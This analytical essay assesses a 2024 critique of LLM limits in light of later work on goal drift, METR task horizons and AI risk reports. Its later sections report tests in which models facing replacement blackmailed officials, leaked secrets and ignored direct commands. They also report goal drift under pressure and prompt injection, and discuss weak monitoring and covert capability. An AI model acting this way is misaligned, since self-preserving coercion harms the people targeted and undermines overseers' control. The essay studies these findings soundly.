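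The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was more of a joint effort. The hypothesis, from 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved it together with the company's model Claude. He says, as reported in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is evidence of what a strong mathematician and a model can do together, but not of what Claude would have found alone.

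Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. That is probably more Lean code than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians used several proof-checkers to confirm that all the steps were valid. Krishnan had argued that long chains of reasoning would need a lot of outside support, and Lean provides that kind of support.

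Krishnan also wrote in 2024 that a model would have to tell people which rules it had learned before they could know that it had generalised. The Riemann proof doesn't meet that standard. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet have an explanation they can follow. But this objection concerns whether people can understand the proof. The proof is correct either way, and the theorem was not in anyone's training data.

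Krishnan could reply that both results lie in the gaps between existing work. His 2024 essay compared a language model to a slice of the Library of Babel, Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary library of every possible book. The slice contains the books already written and those close to them. He expected models to speed up discoveries within an established framework. On that reading, the two proofs are compatible with his view, but only because "beyond the training data" now means something that very few human proofs achieve either, since mathematicians also combine and extend known methods.

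## Goal drift, agents and risk

In *What can LLMs never do?*, Krishnan treats goal drift as the common cause of LLMs' failures at Wordle, word grids and automata, and as the reason nobody could yet trust an agent with a long job. He uses the term for three things that can happen separately.

Krishnan sometimes uses "goal drift" to mean compounding error, where each added step in a task makes a mistake more likely. Elsewhere he means misplaced attention, where the prompt contains the information the model needs but the model uses the wrong part. He also uses the term for cases where other instructions displace the original ones, as in prompt injection.

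Calculation slips, misplaced attention and obedience to the wrong instructions are different failures with different remedies. A model adding up a long column of figures can make a mistake on the fortieth line even when its attention is on the right numbers, and a model that obeys a command hidden in a web page may carry it out without error. Checking catches slips, a better organised prompt helps with attention, and developers can train models to rank the system prompt, which contains an operator's standing instructions, above text that arrives later.

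### Memory or drift

The main research Krishnan cites for goal drift is about memory. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks, such as reversing a string or adding binary numbers. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks problems by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them. The easiest need only a fixed number of internal states. Harder ones need a stack, where the machine can reach only the top item, or a tape, where it can reach every item.

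The networks practised on strings of up to 40 symbols and then faced strings of 41 to 500. The basic recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and carries a state forward. Some versions of it also had a stack or a tape. These are the best scores on three of the tasks, where guessing would get about 50%:

| Task | Recurrent network | With a stack | With a tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
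| Is the number of 1s even? | 100% | 100% | 100% | 52.0% |
| Reverse a string | 62.0% | 100% | 100% | 62.3% |
| Write a string twice | 50.3% | 52.8% | 100% | 52.8% |

Krishnan quotes the paper's summary of these results as evidence of goal drift. But each network learned a single task and received no instructions, so it had no goal to drift from. With a tape added, the recurrent network went from guessing to a perfect score at writing a string twice, as one would expect if it had lacked memory. Delétang and colleagues attribute the transformers' failures to the lack of a memory that can grow with the input, and suspect that the way transformers represent position also contributes. At 50 symbols, the activity in a transformer's first layer still resembled its activity in training, but at 150 it looked completely different. The Life transformers that failed on larger grids had a similar problem.

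Unlike a chatbot, the networks in the main tests also could not read back their own output, so they had no scratch pad. Only recurrent networks received a stack or tape, so the results don't show how much a transformer would gain from one.

The reader who blamed the failures on missing storage therefore had a good case. The simplest task in the table requires a machine to remember only whether the count so far is odd or even, and the transformers did barely better than chance. Krishnan's tests can't separate the two explanations, because each extra round of Wordle both gives the model more clues to combine and makes the text longer. Separating them would require a test that lengthens the text without adding anything to remember.

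His claim that attention is static doesn't support his argument either, since the attention weights change with every token. Prompt injection, which Krishnan offers as an example of drift, shows that a few added words can shift a model's focus too easily. He could say instead that training fixes the procedure for choosing the attention weights, and that this procedure often measures relevance poorly. That claim is more plausible, but developers can improve the procedure by training the model differently, without a new architecture.

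### How errors add up

Krishnan wrote that he didn't know why models make more mistakes as the number of steps grows. Ordinary probability explains much of it. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the job, the chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
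| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This calculation assumes the same accuracy at every step. Drift would mean that accuracy per step falls as the job goes on, and a list of failed long tasks isn't enough to tell whether it does. Krishnan also quotes the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who attributed the slow arrival of agents to "nines of reliability", meaning the difference between 99% and 99.9%. That explanation doesn't require models to lose focus during a task.

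The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Krishnan made the second assumption explicit when he wrote that a model can't stop halfway through a grid and recheck it when something looks wrong. Reasoning models now routinely do this in their chains of thought, and a coding agent can run its program, read the error message and try again.

Even imperfect checking helps a great deal. *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026), a blog post, gives the example of a system that makes a mistake 10% of the time. An equally accurate second pass should find 90% of the mistakes, leaving an error rate of about 1%. If the agent in the top row of the table had a checker that caught nine errors in ten, and the agent then corrected them, its success rate over 100 steps would rise from 37% to about 90%.

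Krishnan considered a similar remedy. He likened a model's mistakes to bits flipped by cosmic rays in a computer, which engineers can handle by comparing three copies. He objected, however, that every extra call to a model takes time and money. Still, an agent that is right on 99% of steps would get through 100 steps about 97% of the time if it did each step three times and went with the majority.

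These figures are too optimistic when a model makes the same mistake each time. DeepSeek kept ruling out the right place for the D in "vivid" even after correctly saying where the D was in "moldy". Asking it three times might well have produced three wrong answers. Checking works best when it relies on something other than the model's own judgement, such as a test that the program must pass.

### Measuring drift in agents

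*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) later gave goal drift a narrower, measurable meaning, defining it as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its original instructions. Under this definition, an agent that invests badly while still trying to maximise profits as instructed has not drifted.

In the experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each managed a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Profitable companies had high emissions, so it could not do both. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news stories and emails that favoured the other goal but never directly ordered it to switch. The drift score compares its investments with those it made without such pressure.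 If it put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

All four models drifted to some extent. When the prompt simply stated the goal, final scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. A more emphatic prompt, which told the agent this was its only goal, removed nearly all the drift.

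Agents had more trouble in another version, where they had to pursue profits until they met a target and then return to their main goal of cutting emissions. The longer they had pursued profits, the more they tended to drift. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and about 90,000 tokens, but in the hardest version it often failed to sell the ones it already held.

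To find the cause, Arike and colleagues then replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and drift fell sharply in most cases. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. They concluded that agents tend to copy the pattern of behaviour in their context, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

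This finding only partly supports Krishnan. He was right that accumulated context can pull an agent away from its goal. But he thought models lose focus as the context grows, and here length alone had little effect. The agents seem to have drifted because their context contained too many examples of themselves doing something else.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the newer models stayed on the profit goal for 30 quarters with only minor fluctuations. GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

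The newer models did worse when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B kept pursuing the wrong goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably recovered. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to rank patients, most of the new models recovered much better. Menon and colleagues suggest this was because ranking patients is simpler than managing a portfolio.

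They also tested displaced instructions by giving the models a system prompt and then a user message that set the opposite goal. Qwen3-235B obeyed the system prompt more often than most other models, though it was among the most prone to inherited drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user, though they had resisted ordinary pressure well. A model can therefore be good at resisting drift and bad at keeping to the system prompt when the user contradicts it, or the reverse, which is a reason not to use one name for both failures.

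### How long a task agents can do

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, measures the difficulty of the tasks agents can complete by how long a skilled person would need, not how long the agent takes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives each model a 50% time horizon, the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

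Claude 3 Opus, one of the best models when Krishnan wrote his essay, had a horizon of about four minutes. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, had a horizon of about 17 hours, according to *Current Limitations of LLMs*. The same post puts the model's horizon at about three hours for 80% success and four minutes for 99%. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more short tasks.

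Under the simple formula, which assumes a constant error rate, an agent that completed 99% of four-minute tasks would complete 50% of tasks lasting a little under five hours. The reported figure is 17 hours, so agents do better on long tasks than their results on short ones would suggest. This is the opposite of what one would expect if agents generally lost track of their work as they went on. The comparison is rough because METR fits a smooth curve to its results, and the curve's shape affects the numbers.

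Failures also don't seem to be independent. METR found that a GPT-5 agent, given tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each step carried the same small risk of failure, tasks of similar length would all have mixed results. Many failures must come from something in the particular task that the agent can't do, and retrying won't fix those.

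Agents can do some tasks that would take people far longer than 17 hours. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a test called MirrorCode, in which an agent recreates a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some of the test's tasks that would take people weeks.

Real jobs are harder than these tests, which come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Jobs tend to involve other people and results that a program can't score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR also expects time horizons to vary greatly between fields. A 17-hour horizon in software therefore doesn't mean an agent can do two days of an experienced employee's work.

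Something like misplaced attention persists in the most capable models. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 before its release, the model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. But it occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

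Krishnan forecast that agents would stay unreliable without much outside support. That was reasonable in 2024 and is still partly true, because agents benefit from tools, tests and human review. But they can now do much longer tasks, and developers achieved this without the new architecture he called for.

### Missing context or hidden goals

Krishnan's 2024 essay discusses whether agents will be useful, not whether they will be dangerous. He turned to dangerous behaviour in July 2025 in *Seeing like an LLM*, which applies his earlier theory of attention to three cases.

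In the most serious case, Anthropic placed models from several developers in fictional companies, where they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. In some tests, models blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors. Krishnan also discusses xAI's chatbot Grok, which praised Hitler and called itself MechaHitler, and Project Vend, in which Anthropic had Claude run a small vending business. Customers talked Claude into bad deals, and it lost money on tungsten cubes.

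Krishnan thinks that the models behaved this way because they lacked context and made up their own, though some people see a sign of a hidden, hostile self. If a situation reads like a story in which the machine turns to blackmail, the model plays that part. He attributes Grok's outbursts to instructions to be politically incorrect and to rely on whatever posts it found. He proposes giving models much more background about the task, the available tools and what to do when stuck.

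This explanation fits Project Vend fairly well but the other cases less well. By Krishnan's own account, Grok had plenty of context, but the context was bad. His theory has also changed since 2024, when he thought models failed to use information that was in the prompt. Here he says people never gave them the information. Both can happen, but better attention would help only with the first.

The blackmail tests are the hardest to explain this way. In a footnote to *Seeing like an LLM*, Krishnan quotes Anthropic's summary, including the finding that models "often disobeyed direct commands to avoid such behaviors". In those runs, the relevant instruction was in the prompt. Anthropic also had Claude judge whether it was in a test or a real deployment, and Claude misbehaved more when it said the situation was real. If it had blackmailed people only because it took the scenario for a game, it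 should have misbehaved more when it said it was in a test.

Krishnan could answer that a model that says "this is real" is still playing a role. The tests also don't prove that the models have a hidden self, because Anthropic designed them so that the model could avoid replacement or achieve its goals only through harmful behaviour. But a blackmail email harms the person who receives it whether the model was playing a role or pursuing a goal of its own.

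The difference matters more for prevention. If missing context causes the behaviour, operators can supply it and expect the behaviour to stop. More context won't fix the problem if the model has a persistent goal, because it may behave well under observation and pursue the goal elsewhere. Models sometimes disobeyed explicit commands, so operators can't rely on better prompts alone in either case.

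### Does unreliability make agents safe?

*Current Limitations of LLMs* argues that an agent that can't finish a week's work probably can't carry out a secret plan that takes months. Its author doesn't expect superintelligence to be a big threat until developers have fixed most of the current weaknesses, especially unreliability. The argument is sound for plans that need many correct steps in a row. It doesn't cover harm that takes only a few steps, such as sending a blackmail email or deleting a database, and unreliability can itself cause accidents.

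The number of attempts matters too. A plan with a 1% chance of success has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 independent attempts. That assumes nobody notices the failures and stops the agent, so the safety of an unreliable agent depends partly on how well people monitor it.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's *Risk Report* (2026). The company's report first claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and one limitation it lists is that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

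In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) evaluated that assessment for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal report.

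Reassurances based on limited capabilities, such as Anthropic's first claim, weaken as agents improve. Raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of completing a 100-step task from 37% to 90%, whether the task is useful or harmful. Menon and colleagues point out that goal drift, agents' inability to hold to a goal over long periods, currently limits the risk from deception, and that agents that resist it may also be harder to correct.

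Showing what models can't do is also becoming harder. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that the newest models failed relatively few of the tasks in its test suite. By June, METR could not use 38 of its hardest software tasks to set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.
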